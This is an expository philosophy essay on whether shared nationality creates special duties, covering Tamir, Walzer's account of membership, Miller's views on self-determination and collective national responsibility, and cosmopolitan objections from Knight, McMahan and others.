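As Kirloskar-Steinbach describes Tamir's 1993 plan, several nations would live under one neutral state instead of each having its own, and each would have a share of the state's public life. Even nations with authoritarian traditions would have a share, because their members value them.

In *Why Nationalism*, Tamir (2019) is more concerned with what holds a state together. Several chapters discuss the alliance of rich and poor within a nation, which she calls the cross-class coalition, and its breakdown. In a preface added in 2020, she responds to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who had called patriotism the exact opposite of nationalism. She thinks the two are much the same, since both grow from love of one's own, which she calls one of the most natural human instincts. She also returns here to the magic pronoun "my".

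Macron hoped that loyalty to laws and principles could replace loyalty to a particular history and way of life. Tamir argues that purely civic patriotism cannot sustain itself and in practice always takes on national content. French secularism looks like a universal principle to many of the French, but Muslims in Marseille may experience it as one nation's habits. She mentions Germany, the United States and most of the Nordic countries as other places where the line between inclusive patriotism and exclusive nationalism has blurred. These examples show that civic and national loyalty are hard to keep apart, but they don't establish her stronger claim that civic loyalty cannot survive on its own.

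Tamir's earlier book dealt mostly with what people may ask of a state on behalf of their culture. Her later one focuses more on what a state needs from its people, and in it she is readier to talk about exclusion. She complains that progressives refuse to discuss the terms of membership, and that when newcomers ask who can join, it is disingenuous to answer that everybody can. She thinks liberal nationalists should have a policy about who may enter, and should treat outsiders already living among them with equal concern and respect.

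### Membership as the first good

In *Membership*, the second chapter of *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer begins by asking who may enter a community. Theories of justice usually take a group of people for granted and ask how they should divide money, offices or medical care, but somebody must first have decided who is in the group. Walzer therefore treats membership as the primary good that people distribute. Its value is clear from the position of a stateless person, who can trade in the market like anyone else but has no secure share in the goods that a community provides collectively, even public health, because the community can always expel her.

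There are two ways to make everyone equal in membership. Either nobody would be a member of anything, and people would meet like travelers in a desert, or everyone would belong to a single global state. Walzer does not expect either arrangement soon, and he opposes both. He argues by comparing countries with smaller groups that people know from experience.

A country might be like a neighborhood, where people move in and out as they please and residents can be unfriendly but cannot refuse anyone entry. Some nineteenth-century economists wanted this. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, writing in the 1890s, thought it might be an ideal for the future but worried that for now it would weaken patriotism, hinder efforts to help the poor and damage culture and political life. Walzer replies that the worries about the poor and about culture depend on the one about patriotism. Free movement might well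 raise the living standards of the world's poor overall, so officials have a special reason to worry about their own poor only if members owe one another something they do not owe strangers.

Walzer also thinks that open countries would produce closed neighborhoods. In seventeenth-century England, each parish paid for its own poor relief, and local people tried to keep out newcomers who looked likely to need it. Knocking down the walls of the state, he writes, would "create a thousand petty fortresses". He thinks a global state could knock those down too, but only by producing a world of uprooted people without distinct cultures. The parish example supports his view that people who pay for a common fund want to control who draws on it. It is weaker evidence about how large the fund can be, since England later moved poor relief to the national level, which removed the parishes' reason to keep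 people out.

Walzer compares countries to clubs because they may choose whom to admit but may not stop anyone from leaving. In the United States, Congress makes the choice. But countries also resemble families, because many citizens feel bound to take in certain people they have not chosen. After the First World War, Greece had to take in the Greeks driven out of Turkey, and after the Second, the two German states received millions of Germans expelled from Poland and Czechoslovakia. Walzer thinks a nation-state should be a refuge for members of the nation, whether or not they are its citizens, and he sees this as a central purpose of such states.

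In Walzer's view, nationality can give an outsider a claim to enter a state, but a state has no right to expel people for lacking it. He holds that people have a right to a place where they have made their lives, and that a new state must accept whoever already lives in its territory. The Austrian socialist Otto Bauer had suggested separating nations from territory, so that people could keep their nationality wherever they lived in an empire, as they keep a religion. Walzer took the phrase "communities of character" from Bauer and uses it for lasting associations whose members have a special commitment to one another and a special sense of their common life. But he thought Bauer's plan would fail, because these nations had developed on particular pieces of land and their leaders knew that welfare and schooling are easiest to organize by territory. Walzer argues that communities of character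 could not exist without some power to admit and exclude.

Walzer spends less time than Miller on why members owe one another more. He says that people who share a common life have much stronger duties to one another than people who do not, and treats these duties as part of what a common life is. It is also hard to tell which group's common life he means. Miller, in *Justice for Earthlings*, asks what must be true of a group for principles of distributive justice to apply within it, and finds Walzer's answer less clear than it might be. Walzer's chapter usually refers to the political community, which includes everyone under a state's laws, but its examples of the Greeks and the Germans depend on a nation that extends beyond the state.

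### What members owe to strangers

Walzer accepts that outsiders have claims too. His principle of mutual aid requires anyone to help a stranger in urgent need if the risks and costs are fairly low. I must stop to help an injured man I find by the road, but I do not have to take him into my home for the rest of his life.

The principle of mutual aid can require more of a country than of a person, because a large community can spread the burden so widely that hardly anyone notices it, and because admitting a stranger to a country does not mean living with him. An Australian immigration minister defended the old White Australia policy by comparing the nation to a household whose head decides who lives there. Walzer replies that white Australians occupied only a small part of a vast territory, and that their only claim to the rest was having taken it from the Aboriginal population before anyone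 else came. He doubts that we would call thousands of people from Southeast Asia aggressors if famine drove them to fight their way in. In his view, Australians had to choose between giving up some land to stay white and keeping the land as a multiracial society.

A rich country can sometimes meet its duty by sending wealth abroad instead of admitting people. But refugees need membership, which no country can export. Walzer thinks their claim is strongest against a country that helped to make them refugees, as the United States did in Vietnam, or that encouraged them to resist, as Western governments did in Hungary before 1956. A refugee who has already arrived can claim asylum, because sending him back would mean using force against a desperate person. Walzer admits that he cannot say exactly why refugees who cross the border should have a stronger claim than those who do not. He assumes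 that a country's liability has limits, but says he does not know how to specify them.

Walzer's principle of mutual aid would probably allow the government in Miller's example to keep the vaccine doses its vulnerable citizens need, because sending them away would be more than a small sacrifice. Sending the surplus is a small sacrifice, so the principle would make it a duty, while Miller's example describes it as a government's practice.

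Walzer is much stricter about outsiders who live and work in the country. Around 1970 several rich European countries recruited guest workers for hard and unpopular jobs, until foreigners made up 10 to 15 percent of the industrial workforce. Many lived in barracks, could not vote, and had to leave if they lost their jobs. Walzer compares them to the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who had to help defend the city but had no say in governing it. He calls the citizens in both cases tyrants. The workers signed contracts, but he argues that consenting once cannot justify the power to keep making new decisions about them. In his view, members may favor one another over people abroad, but a democracy must give everyone it admits to live and work there a route to citizenship.

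### Who decides what a society believes

For Walzer, membership entitles a person to a share in the community's goods, and the size of the share depends on what the goods mean to the members. *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics* (Kelly 2001) gives some of his examples. Medieval Christians believed that church offices existed for the service of God, so selling them to the rich was unjust. Communities should provide for whatever they recognize as needs, and these differ between communities. The Athenians, for example, counted public drama festivals among theirs. Walzer says about all goods roughly what Miller says about duties in Arden and Corra. *Society against societies* (Clark 2007) quotes him as saying that a just society is one whose life is "faithful to the shared understandings" of its members.

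The main objection is that members often do not share an understanding. In Kelly's example, everyone may agree that the community should support disabled people but disagree about whether this means a ramp, a pension or a full-time carer. Clark reports similar complaints from Brian Barry and Ronald Dworkin. Barry thinks that we understand money simply as a claim on goods and services, and that this implies nothing about who should have how much of it. Dworkin points out that Americans argue about medical care by appealing to equality, need or rights, so if their shared understandings settle anything, it is that people should look beyond them. The problem is worse in large mixed societies, and *Moral Membership in a Postliberal State* (2011) questions whether Walzer's idea of a shared moral understanding fits the United States.

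Walzer accepts that people interpret the same values in incompatible ways. He thinks an interpretation becomes authoritative when it emerges from a continuing democratic process, which Kelly takes to mean mainly voting. But a person who loses a vote may reasonably ask why the majority's view of justice should bind her conscience as well as her conduct. Kelly takes Walzer's reply to be that the dominant morality has made all of us, including dissenters, the moral beings we are. This reply seems too weak. If a daughter is brought up to believe that women should obey their husbands, that belief shapes much of her character, but she is not mistaken about who she is when she rejects it.

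Clark argues against the idea that shared meanings belong to separate societies. A man in Manchester could say that his society is Britain, the West, capitalism or the Catholic Church. Each is a real network with its own boundaries, and they overlap. If people share meanings across all of them, a critic abroad may share enough of a country's meanings to criticize it. This argument is effective against the claim that outsiders cannot understand a society well enough to judge it, but less effective against the more modest view that the British should decide how Britain pays for hospitals.

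The objection becomes serious when most people in a place agree on something terrible. A caste society that lives by its own beliefs seems just by Walzer's standard, and Clark reads him as holding that nobody can criticize it for failing to be egalitarian. Walzer can reply within his own theory that a society rarely believes only one thing, so critics can hold it to its better ideals. His treatment of the metics is an example. Kelly takes him to say that there are no clear grounds for claiming Athens owed them citizenship, because Athenians understood citizenship as inherited. But Walzer also notes that Athens occasionally made individual metics citizens, and that it rewarded some with citizenship for helping to restore democracy in 403 BC. He cites Aristotle's complaint that resident foreigners in large cities easily came to share in political rights. An Athenian critic could have used this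 evidence. Still, the metics' claim to justice should not depend on whether such a precedent exists.

In later books, especially *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer added a minimum of human rights that applies everywhere. He did not derive it from a common human culture, since he thought that humanity has members but no memory. According to Kelly, the minimum consists of what different societies' moralities, each with its own local sources, turn out to have in common. This lets Walzer condemn murder and slavery in any country. Kelly objects that it also lets culture reduce the minimum. If nine societies believe that girls have a right to go to school and a tenth does not, the minimum excludes that right, which the girls in the tenth society need it to include. She would have societies work out the minimum together, on terms that each could reasonably expect the others to accept. That gives the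 girls a better argument, but the argument's authority no longer comes from what their own society believes.

### Where Miller, Tamir and Walzer part

Tamir, Walzer and Miller would disagree about, for example, a woman in Buenos Aires whose Danish parents raised her to think of herself as a Dane, and a Turkish welder who has lived in Copenhagen for twelve years and does not want to be Danish. For Tamir, the woman is a fellow national if she identifies with the nation and the Danes recognize her. The welder is not, though he may become one. Walzer would give the welder the stronger claim, because he thinks Denmark must offer him citizenship however he feels about being Danish, while the woman could expect to be taken in if Argentina persecuted her. Miller would ask how far each takes part in Danish public culture, and would base the welder's share of the welfare state on citizenship until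 he took part.

Tamir, Miller and Walzer also differ on how people can be mistaken about their communities. On Tamir's account, a person can hardly be wrong about whether she has duties to a group, because a sincere sense of belonging is enough. Miller allows that people can feel bound to a group that has no real claim on them. Walzer mostly asks whether a whole community has understood its own values properly, and he thinks a majority can misunderstand them even though its decision stands.

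| | What creates the duty | What fixes its content | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Membership in a community that is valuable in itself and not inherently unjust | The nation's public culture, formed in open debate | Human rights |
| Tamir | A sense of belonging, whatever the group's moral worth | What members take their shared identity to require | Outsiders' significantly more urgent needs, and other moral duties |
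| Walzer | A common life in a political community | Shared social meanings, with disputes left to democratic politics | Mutual aid, a route to citizenship for residents, and in later work minimal human rights |

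## How a nation governs itself and answers for what it does

Miller argues that because a nation can act as a group, it has a claim to run its own affairs, and its members should generally live with the results. Together, these conclusions give him a further argument for partiality, because a people that is entitled to decide how to use what it has cannot owe outsiders an equal share of everything it produces.

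### Two conditions of self-determination

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a self-determining nation needs room to make collective choices about things that matter to its members. It also needs a way of deciding that lets all of them see the outcome as expressing their collective will.

A state is sovereign if no legal authority stands above it, but it can still have little room to choose. A landlocked country that buys all its gas from one neighbor, for example, may lose its supply whenever its parliament considers a treaty the neighbor dislikes. Scotland is not sovereign, yet its parliament decides a good deal about Scottish schools and hospitals. Every country faces some outside pressure, so self-determination is a matter of degree, and a nation can claim only an adequate measure of it. That must include authority over the land the nation regards as its home.

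Elections alone do not make a nation's decisions its members' own. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's people are Catholic and 40 percent are Protestant, and the Catholic parties use every majority they win to close Protestant schools. The Protestants can vote, but they have little reason to regard the results as theirs. Policies they would not have chosen could still be theirs if they could see them as a reasonable expression of values they hold. Elections may not be necessary either. John Rawls described "decent hierarchical peoples", whose rulers follow a religious doctrine that nearly everyone accepts. Such a people might be self-determining to some extent if dissenters can speak without fear and the rulers govern in line with what people believe.

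Both conditions assume a group that makes the decisions. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, argues that this group should be a nation, because its members share an identity that lets them see themselves as co-authors of what is done in their name. He contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's view that people who cannot avoid living side by side must submit to a common law. Kant's view explains why people need a state, but not why they should share it with one set of neighbors rather than another. It also makes annexation hard to condemn. If Germany annexed Denmark and gave every Dane full German citizenship, no Dane would lose the vote, but most people would think that the Danes had lost something. Miller admits that choosing the nation is awkward too, because recent immigrants who do not identify with it are supposed to be co-authors of policies they may deeply oppose.

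### Why self-government might matter

The instrumental argument for self-determination is that a group usually understands its own wishes better than even kind outsiders do. Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, develop it for what they call encompassing groups. These have a culture that shapes their members' careers, pastimes and family lives, and people belong to them because of who they are, not what they achieve. Nations and some religious groups qualify, but the fiction-reading public does not. Self-government is often worth having because members' opportunities and self-respect depend partly on how the group is doing, and groups without power of their own often suffer persecution or neglect. The case is weaker for a group that would become poorer and more quarrelsome if it governed itself.

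Margalit and Raz distinguish whether independence would be best from who should decide. They would prefer an impartial international tribunal to decide, but no such body could enforce its rulings. So they give the decision to the group, if it forms a substantial majority in the territory and an overwhelming majority of its members lastingly want a state. The new state must also be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and it must take steps to avoid gravely damaging other countries. They add that the group must act for the right reasons, and they deny that Katanga, a province of the Congo, could claim independence in order to keep its uranium mines for itself. This places an important limit on using self-determination to justify keeping wealth at home.

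Other philosophers think self-government is valuable apart from its results. One argument begins with individual autonomy. Belonging to a nation is an important part of who people are, and they need to express it in public life. Public life includes politics, so the nation needs a political life of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this conclusion to Margalit and Raz, but they set out the argument to reject it. They accept that people should be able to fight politically for their group's interests, but think they can do so in a state that several nations share, as when a Catalan campaigns for Catalan causes in Madrid.

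The philosopher Christopher Wellman connects autonomy with self-government more directly. He argues that the reason people should control their own lives is also a reason for outsiders not to interfere with groups whose decisions those people help to make. Allen Buchanan replies that someone who takes part in a democratic decision is not self-governing, because "he or she is governed by the majority". Suppose a woman and two million others vote against joining a currency union and lose to three million. She would have had hardly less control over her money if a foreign power had imposed the currency. Buchanan seems right that her vote gives her nothing like the control she has over her marriage or her career. She may still resent a foreign decree more than a lost vote, since at home she had a hearing and can try again. But that has more to do with her standing among the people who overruled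 her than with her autonomy.

Andrew Altman and Wellman do appeal to standing. They argue that denying self-government to a group that is able and willing to govern itself disrespects its members. Colonial rule is the clearest case, because it treats capable people as unfit to run a state. The argument is less persuasive for nations inside a democracy. If the British government refused to let Scotland become independent, Scots would still be equal citizens of the United Kingdom, and the refusal would not imply that they were unable to run a country.

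In *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, Maguire (2024) tries to explain why nations in particular deserve this respect. He argues that people in an intrinsically valuable relationship have a claim to run it themselves, and that fellow nationals have such a relationship. Two friends, for example, could reasonably resent a third person who planned all their holidays, even if he planned them well. But Maguire's argument depends on the intrinsic value of national membership, which was also what Miller found hardest to establish. *Decolonization and self-determination* (2015) instead appeals to the interest that persistently alienated groups have in redrawing political boundaries. This argument would cover colonized peoples and perhaps some Scots because of their alienation, whether or not they formed a nation.

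### Outcome and remedial responsibility

Miller argued in a 2004 article, and at greater length in his 2007 book *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, that a nation entitled to make its own choices should usually bear the consequences when those choices turn out badly.

Miller's argument depends on what he calls outcome responsibility. Tinnevelt (2009), in *Collective Responsibility, National Peoples, and the International Order*, explains that an agent has it for a gain or loss that we can properly credit or debit to that agent. It requires genuine agency, beyond merely causing the outcome, but not intent or fault. In one of Miller's examples, a driver who damages somebody's car while rushing a patient to the hospital may have acted admarably, but he still owes the owner for the repair. To blame him, we would need to show that he faced a morally significant choice, could see what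 was at stake and had control over what he chose.

Remedial responsibility is the responsibility to put a bad situation right. Akhtar (2009) explains in *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, a review that shares its title with Miller's book, that it can fall on people who did not cause the problem. Suppose a mining company's dam bursts and floods a village. The company has outcome responsibility for the flood, so it should normally pay for the rescue and the rebuilding. If the company is bankrupt, a nearby town with boats may have to help because it can, and a landowner whose fields the flood irrigated may have to help because he gained. Moral fault or membership in the same community can also connect someone to the victims. Brooks reports in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that Miller has no formula for weighing these connections and thinks we have to rely on our intuitions.

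### The mob and the factory

Miller uses two models to show that a group can have outcome responsibility. The first is the like-minded group, such as a mob rampaging through a neighborhood. Some people smash shops, others shout threats, and others run alongside and cheer. It may be impossible to tell how much of the damage each person caused, but they all contributed to something that was bound to hurt people. Miller therefore holds the whole mob liable and starts by dividing the liability equally. If 200 rioters did 100,000 dollars' worth of damage, each owes 500 dollars, and they can argue among themselves about whether the ringleaders should pay more.

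Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, objects that our ignorance of who did what cannot make everyone equally responsible. If one of two identical twins has committed a murder and nobody can find out which, a court must not punish both. The comparison is a little unfair to Miller, because his rioters all took part in the riot, while one of the twins is innocent.

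Steinhoff's criticism is stronger where Miller applies the model to people who took no part in the violence. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Miller argues that white Southerners after the American Civil War shared responsibility for racist attacks because they helped sustain the climate of opinion behind them. He includes those who spoke out against the attacks. Steinhoff points out that a sincere opponent is not like-minded. And if taking part in the community were enough, Black Southerners would share responsibility for the attacks on themselves.

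Miller's other model, the cooperative practice, does not require people to think alike. He imagines an employee-controlled firm whose manufacturing process puts chemicals into a river. A cleaner process would cost more, and after a debate, a majority of the employees votes to keep the existing one. If the firm later has to clean up the river, Miller thinks the employees who voted for the cleaner process must pay their share, because they earned their wages from the dirtier one, the firm treats them fairly, and they had a fair chance to change its policy. He does not blame them. He compares them to citizens who lose a vote and must normally go along with the result, unless it is so offensive that disobedience would be justified.

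Steinhoff replies with the example of a club whose members play sports on Sundays and then go to a bar, where one member, Lee, regularly starts fights. Another member, Wong, voted to expel Lee but lost. Wong enjoys the club and has a say in running it, but surely Lee alone should compensate the people he hits. Miller could answer that the fights are Lee's own doing and don't benefit the other members, whereas the pollution is part of how the firm earns everyone's wages.

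Steinhoff also rejects the comparison with voting, because he does not think majorities have this sort of authority. He thinks a pedestrian may cross an empty road against a red light whatever the majority has decided. Few people would say the same about taxes, and anyone who thinks a tax binds those who voted against it already accepts much of Miller's argument about the factory.

### Extending the models to nations

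Miller thinks nations fit both models. As Akhtar explains, Miller appeals to members' sense of belonging together and to the nation's public culture. Members also share in the benefits the nation provides. If a country overfishes the sea it shares with a poorer neighbor, most of its people may approve, and those who disapprove still benefit from the cheap fish.

Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that neither model applies to nations. As a group grows, he says, what its members agree on becomes too vague to have caused any particular outcome. He also thinks a nation differs from an employee-led firm in several ways. One difference is that an employee who hates the firm's pollution can look for another job, while someone who leaves her nation may have to give up her home and the language she works in.

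States declare wars and sign treaties, but Miller holds nations responsible too, and Tinnevelt reports three of his reasons. A state can disappear, as the Nazi state did in 1945, and leave its victims with nobody to claim against. A nation without a state can use terrorism to pursue independence. Miller also thinks that without national responsibility, it is hard to explain why individuals should help compensate people their state has harmed. The last reason seems the weakest. Citizens benefit from their state and can vote in it, so the factory model explains their liability at least as well as that of fellow nationals. Brooks adds that other groups meet Miller's standards too. The Catholic Church has a shared identity and a public culture, and it acts all over the world, so if nations can be responsible as groups, it presumably can be as well.

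Nations also outlive their members. Miller holds that people who inherit benefits from earlier generations can also inherit responsibility for those generations' wrongs. Today's residents of a Dutch port never traded in slaves, but they may enjoy canals and museums that the trade helped to pay for. But a resident whose ancestors were slaves in Suriname enjoys the same canals. If inherited benefit were enough to create responsibility, she would owe compensation, even though she seems to be someone who should receive it.

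The factory model does not apply to unfree societies. The dissenting employees must pay because they had a fair chance to influence the firm, and a dictator's subjects have no such chance. The like-minded model might still apply if most of them share the dictator's aims. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives another reason for holding whole peoples responsible. Parents treat a child as responsible before she fully is, so that she will become so, and Pettit thinks treating a people as answerable for its government can likewise encourage it to take control of that government. Tinnevelt objects that this works only if the child is nearly capable of what her parents expect. Holding a three-year-old responsible for being unable to read is senseless, and a people under totalitarian rule may be just as unable to restrain its rulers.

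### The saver and the spender

Miller's account is relevant to partiality because outcome responsibility covers gains as well as losses. Tinnevelt quotes Miller's claim that inequalities between societies can be justified if they result from decisions for which their members are collectively responsible.

Suppose that Arden and Corra, the two equally rich nations that disagree about dialysis, have the same population, and that each discovers oil worth 100,000 dollars per person. Arden invests all the money, which doubles in value over 25 years, after inflation. Corra spends it on shorter working weeks, festivals and beach houses. By then Arden has 200,000 dollars per person, and Corra has none of its oil money left. If an international authority equalizes what the two countries have, each ends up with 100,000 dollars per person.

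| Dollars per person | Arden | Corra |
|---|---|---|
| Spent at the start | 0 | 100,000 |
| Held after 25 years | 200,000 | 0 |
| Held after equalizing | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total available to spend | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Equalizing has cancelled both choices. Arden gave up 100,000 dollars to have twice as much later, and it gets back only what it gave up. Corra chose to live well now and more modestly later, but it no longer has to live more modestly. If Arden had known this would happen, it would have had no financial reason to save. With ten countries of equal size, savers do even worse, since a country that saves 100 dollars gets back only a tenth of the 200 dollars it becomes, or 20 dollars.

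Rawls had used a similar case in *The Law of Peoples*. As the Mises Review quotes him, one country industrializes while another prefers "a more pastoral and leisurely society", and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls saw no reason to tax the first country to benefit the second. The reviewer asks why the same reasoning should not apply within a country, where Rawls did favor redistribution. If Arden need not share its savings with Corra, perhaps a thrifty Ardener need not share his with a neighbor who spent everything on beach houses.

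In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller describes a view of justice within a society that avoids much of this difficulty. He thinks a society should distribute different goods by different principles, such as jobs by merit and health care by need, rather than aim at overall equality of resources. The thrifty Ardener must then help pay for his neighbor's dialysis, but he does not have to make up for the beach house.

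The example assumes that both countries started equally rich, decided freely and did each other no harm. If Arden had seized its oil field from Corra, Arden would owe Corra the money from the oil. Akhtar reports that Miller also recognizes duties to the global poor that arise from unfair terms of cooperation, or from poverty alone.

Even on these favorable assumptions, the example supports only a permission for Ardeners to keep their savings from Corrans. It does not establish what Ardeners owe one another. The same argument would apply to two monasteries if one saved and the other spent. Shared liability comes closer to supporting a duty. An Ardener who has to help pay for decisions she voted against can demand fair treatment from the other members, because Miller makes it a condition of her liability. No Corran can make that demand of them. But this looks more like reciprocity among citizens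 than a duty of nationality, because the Turkish welder in Copenhagen could make the same demand if he paid Danish taxes and had a vote.

### Children and dissenters

Suppose that 40 percent of Corrans had voted to save the oil money. On Miller's account, they have to accept the poorer future along with everyone else, because they had a fair chance to persuade the majority and they enjoyed the short working weeks too. But a girl born in Corra 20 years after the discovery had no vote, and most of the money was gone before she was born.

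Miller replies that any remedy for the girl has a drawback. Generations overlap, so there is never a point at which the old one has gone and the new one can start afresh. If outsiders make Corra as rich as Arden for her sake, they also rescue the adults who chose to spend. If they do not, she is worse off than an Arden child because of a choice she did not make. He considers this an insoluble dilemma for luck egalitarians, who think that nobody should be worse off than others through no choice of their own.

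The dilemma may be less serious than he thinks. Miller points out that within a country, the government could give every 18-year-old the same capital grant, whether their parents were thrifty or feckless. An international fund might do the same for young Corrans and give nothing to the people who voted to spend. But such a grant could make up for only part of what the girl lacks. If Arden invested its oil money in railways and hospitals, she could have the equivalent in Corra only if somebody built them there, and then her parents would use them too.

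## The case that shared nationality creates no duties of its own

The girl born in Corra 20 years after the oil discovery did nothing to become a Corran. If her mother had lived a few miles away in Arden, the girl would have had better hospitals, and Ardeners would think they owed her more than they owe Corrans. Critics of national partiality doubt that where she was born can matter so much. Some doubt that any unchosen tie can matter that much. Others accept that people owe more to family members, colleagues or fellow citizens, and object only to adding fellow nationals.

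### An accident of birth

Knight (2011), in *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*, turns the complaint that nationality is arbitrary into an argument:

1. Everyone has a claim to equal consideration.
2. People do not get equal consideration if they are worse off because of their race or sex.
3. What makes this a denial of equal consideration is that people are not responsible for their race or sex.
4. So nobody should be worse off because of something for which they are not responsible.

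Hardly anyone is responsible for their nationality, so the conclusion applies to the girl in Corra. Knight and Nils Holtug are both luck egalitarians, and Holtug has also defended the charge of arbitrariness against Miller.

Miller accepts the first two steps but objects that "arbitrary" can mean two things. A feature may be arbitrary because the person who has it is not responsible for it, or because it would be wrong to treat people differently on account of it. The second does not follow from the first. A man born blind is not responsible for his blindness, yet almost everyone thinks he should get help that sighted people do not. Nationality might likewise justify treating people differently even though they did not choose it.

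Knight replies that people's levels of advantage should be equal, not their treatment. Suppose the blind man needs 30,000 dollars a year to live as well as his sighted neighbor lives on 20,000. Giving each of them 25,000 would treat them identically and leave him worse off. The luck egalitarian gives him the extra money because it makes their lives equally good. National partiality makes lives unequal when it leaves a girl in Corra worse off than a girl in Arden with the same needs. Knight's reply seems a good answer to the example of the blind man.

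Miller makes another reply, to Holtug. Suppose an actor gets a film role because he has blue eyes. A luck egalitarian will object that luck has made him better off, but only because she already holds the principle that eye color is irrelevant to how well off people should be. Calling his eye color arbitrary adds nothing to that principle. Nationalists hold a different principle, on which national membership is relevant and so not arbitrary. A critic who simply insists that it is arbitrary begs the question.

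Knight's third step does try to explain why racism is wrong, but the explanation is doubtful. A woman who converts to Islam at 30 has chosen her religion, yet an employer who refuses to promote her because of it wrongs her as much as if she had been born a Muslim. Knight answers that a chosen belief may affect someone's share only through what it leads her to do, such as working less. That restriction is sensible, but it means that responsibility is not the whole explanation. The employer may wrong the convert because her religion has nothing to do with the job, or because he treats her as an inferior. If racism is wrong for reasons like these, it doesn't follow that national partiality is wrong too.

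Knight also accuses Miller of begging the question by assuming that relationships themselves create duties. In Miller's example, a child goes missing. The police should search equally hard for any child, but her parents have an overwhelming reason to search for her, and people in her village have a stronger reason to help than people elsewhere. Knight thinks cosmopolitans can accept all this. Everyone has a duty to protect children, and parents and neighbors search more thoroughly than strangers would, so it makes sense to give them the most demanding part of the work. The example therefore does not show that the parents' duty comes from the relationship itself.

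Jeff McMahan, himself a critic of national partiality, thinks this sort of explanation gets families wrong. McMahan (1997) argues in *The Limits of National Partiality* that few parents could believe they are responsible for their child merely because this is administratively efficient, or that they would be free of this responsibility if another arrangement were better for children in general and worse for their own. If McMahan is right, some duties come directly from relationships people did not choose. Parents cannot usually choose which child they have, and children do not choose their parents. So the fact that nobody chose to be Danish does not show that Danes have no duties to one another.

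The remaining part of the objection is the complaint of people outside the relationship, who did not choose to be outsiders either. Knight accepts that Swedes have some special duties to one another, such as serving on Swedish juries or expressing solidarity, because these take nothing from anyone else. He denies that Swedes owe poor Swedes money that much poorer Somalis need more. The vaccine case is about duties of this second kind, which take something from outsiders.

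### The comparison with racism

The philosopher Paul Gomberg compared national favoritism to racial favoritism in the title of a 1990 article, *Patriotism is Like Racism*. Both lead people to favor others they have mostly never met over outsiders who may need help more. Lichtenberg adds that people condemn racism partly because it makes someone's fate depend on something she cannot control, and favoring fellow nationals usually does the same.

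When Henry Sidgwick listed the people to whom common opinion said we owe special kindness, he included fellow countrymen and suggested that perhaps we should add people of our own race. Many of his Victorian readers probably found both equally natural. Singer (2004) places a speech by the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler directly before a modern list of this kind, in which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre says he inherits debts from his family, city, tribe and nation. In the speech, Himmler said he did not care whether 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging a tank ditch, as long as Germany got the ditch. MacIntyre's list is nothing like this in spirit, but a defender of such lists needs to explain why they should include nation and not race.

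Granting other groups the same right to favor their own does not fully distinguish liberal nationalism from racism. Racists think other people inferior, while a liberal nationalist thinks that Peruvians may favor Peruvians just as Danes may favor Danes. But a landlord who rents only to white tenants has no excuse even if he agrees that black landlords may rent only to black tenants.

A better reply compares what connects the members of each group. McMahan argues that racists rarely value skin color for its own sake and instead treat it as a sign of something else, such as courage or intelligence. But no race consists only of people with these virtues, and many people of other races have them. So the racist must favor people either for their skin color, which does not matter, or for virtues that his race does not reliably have. Members of a nation, as Miller describes it, share more than a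 common trait. White people have no common parliament or pension fund, and no public debate about what they owe one another as white people.

Most people, however, see nothing wrong when members of a persecuted racial minority look after one another. McMahan thinks this solidarity is acceptable because of what has happened to them. He compares them to deaf Americans, many of whom feel as close to other deaf people as fellow nationals feel to each other. Deafness by itself seems to him no more significant than left-handedness, but he thinks their shared exclusion from much of American life gives deaf people a good reason to support one another.

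Davis (2021) makes a similar point about nationality in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*. Davis imagines two beach resorts, each of which happens to be full of tourists from a different country. Terrorists attack each resort because of its guests' nationality. Davis thinks the victims at each resort have reason to favor one another when they share out scarce supplies, but would not if the terrorists had chosen their targets for some other reason.

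These cases help the liberal nationalist, because they suggest that what people have done or suffered together matters more than the traits they share. They do not help defend a nation that admits people by ancestry. Lichtenberg noted in 1996 that ethnic Germans who had spent decades in the Soviet Union could easily become German citizens, while Turks who had lived in Germany all their lives might not be able to. Germany has since loosened these rules. The comparison with racism seems fair when membership depends on ancestry, and liberal nationalists can avoid it only by saying what other than ancestry makes people fellow nationals.

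### Strangers with little in common

McMahan thinks it will be difficult to show that shared nationality creates duties. Most people never meet most of their fellow nationals, so they seem to be connected mainly by similarities of language, religion, customs and values. Many similarities plainly create no duties. When psychologists told people they belonged to a group that tends to overestimate the number of dots on a screen, this was enough to make them favor other supposed overestimators. Feeling warmly toward a group is therefore poor evidence that membership in it matters.

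Shared values look more promising. McMahan suggests that *Star Trek* fans have a more significant bond than Chicago Bulls fans, because a taste for *Star Trek* reflects more of a person's character, while a Bulls fan who moves to Houston may soon be cheering for the Rockets. Fellow nationals often share far more important values, but not all of them do, since most people are born into their nation, whatever their character. Suppose that 70 percent of Danes and 40 percent of Swedes care a great deal about modesty. A Dane who wanted to favor people with that value would have to exclude 30 percent of Danes and include 40 percent of Swedes.

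Even if nationality matched values perfectly, shared values would not give fellow nationals a duty to favor one another. McMahan imagines two philosophers who both value rational argument and are good at it. What they share may permit them to do each other favors, but it does not oblige them to. If it did, either could escape the obligation by becoming a mystic, and a duty should not be so easy to escape.

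The admiration fellow nationals have for one another also gives them no special reason to favor one another. If only people brought up in Denmark admire Danish modesty, their admiration may just be a product of their upbringing. If Danish modesty really is admirable, a Peruvian has as much reason as a Dane to favor modest Danes.

This argument works against the idea of a national character, but Miller does not rely on that idea. He relies more on fellow nationals' mutual commitment than on their similarity. Two brothers can have opposite temperaments and disagree about everything, and still owe each other help. McMahan says in a note that *On Nationality* appeared too late for him to consider. He could still reply that brothers have a life in common, whereas two Danes who have never met have only a belief about each other.

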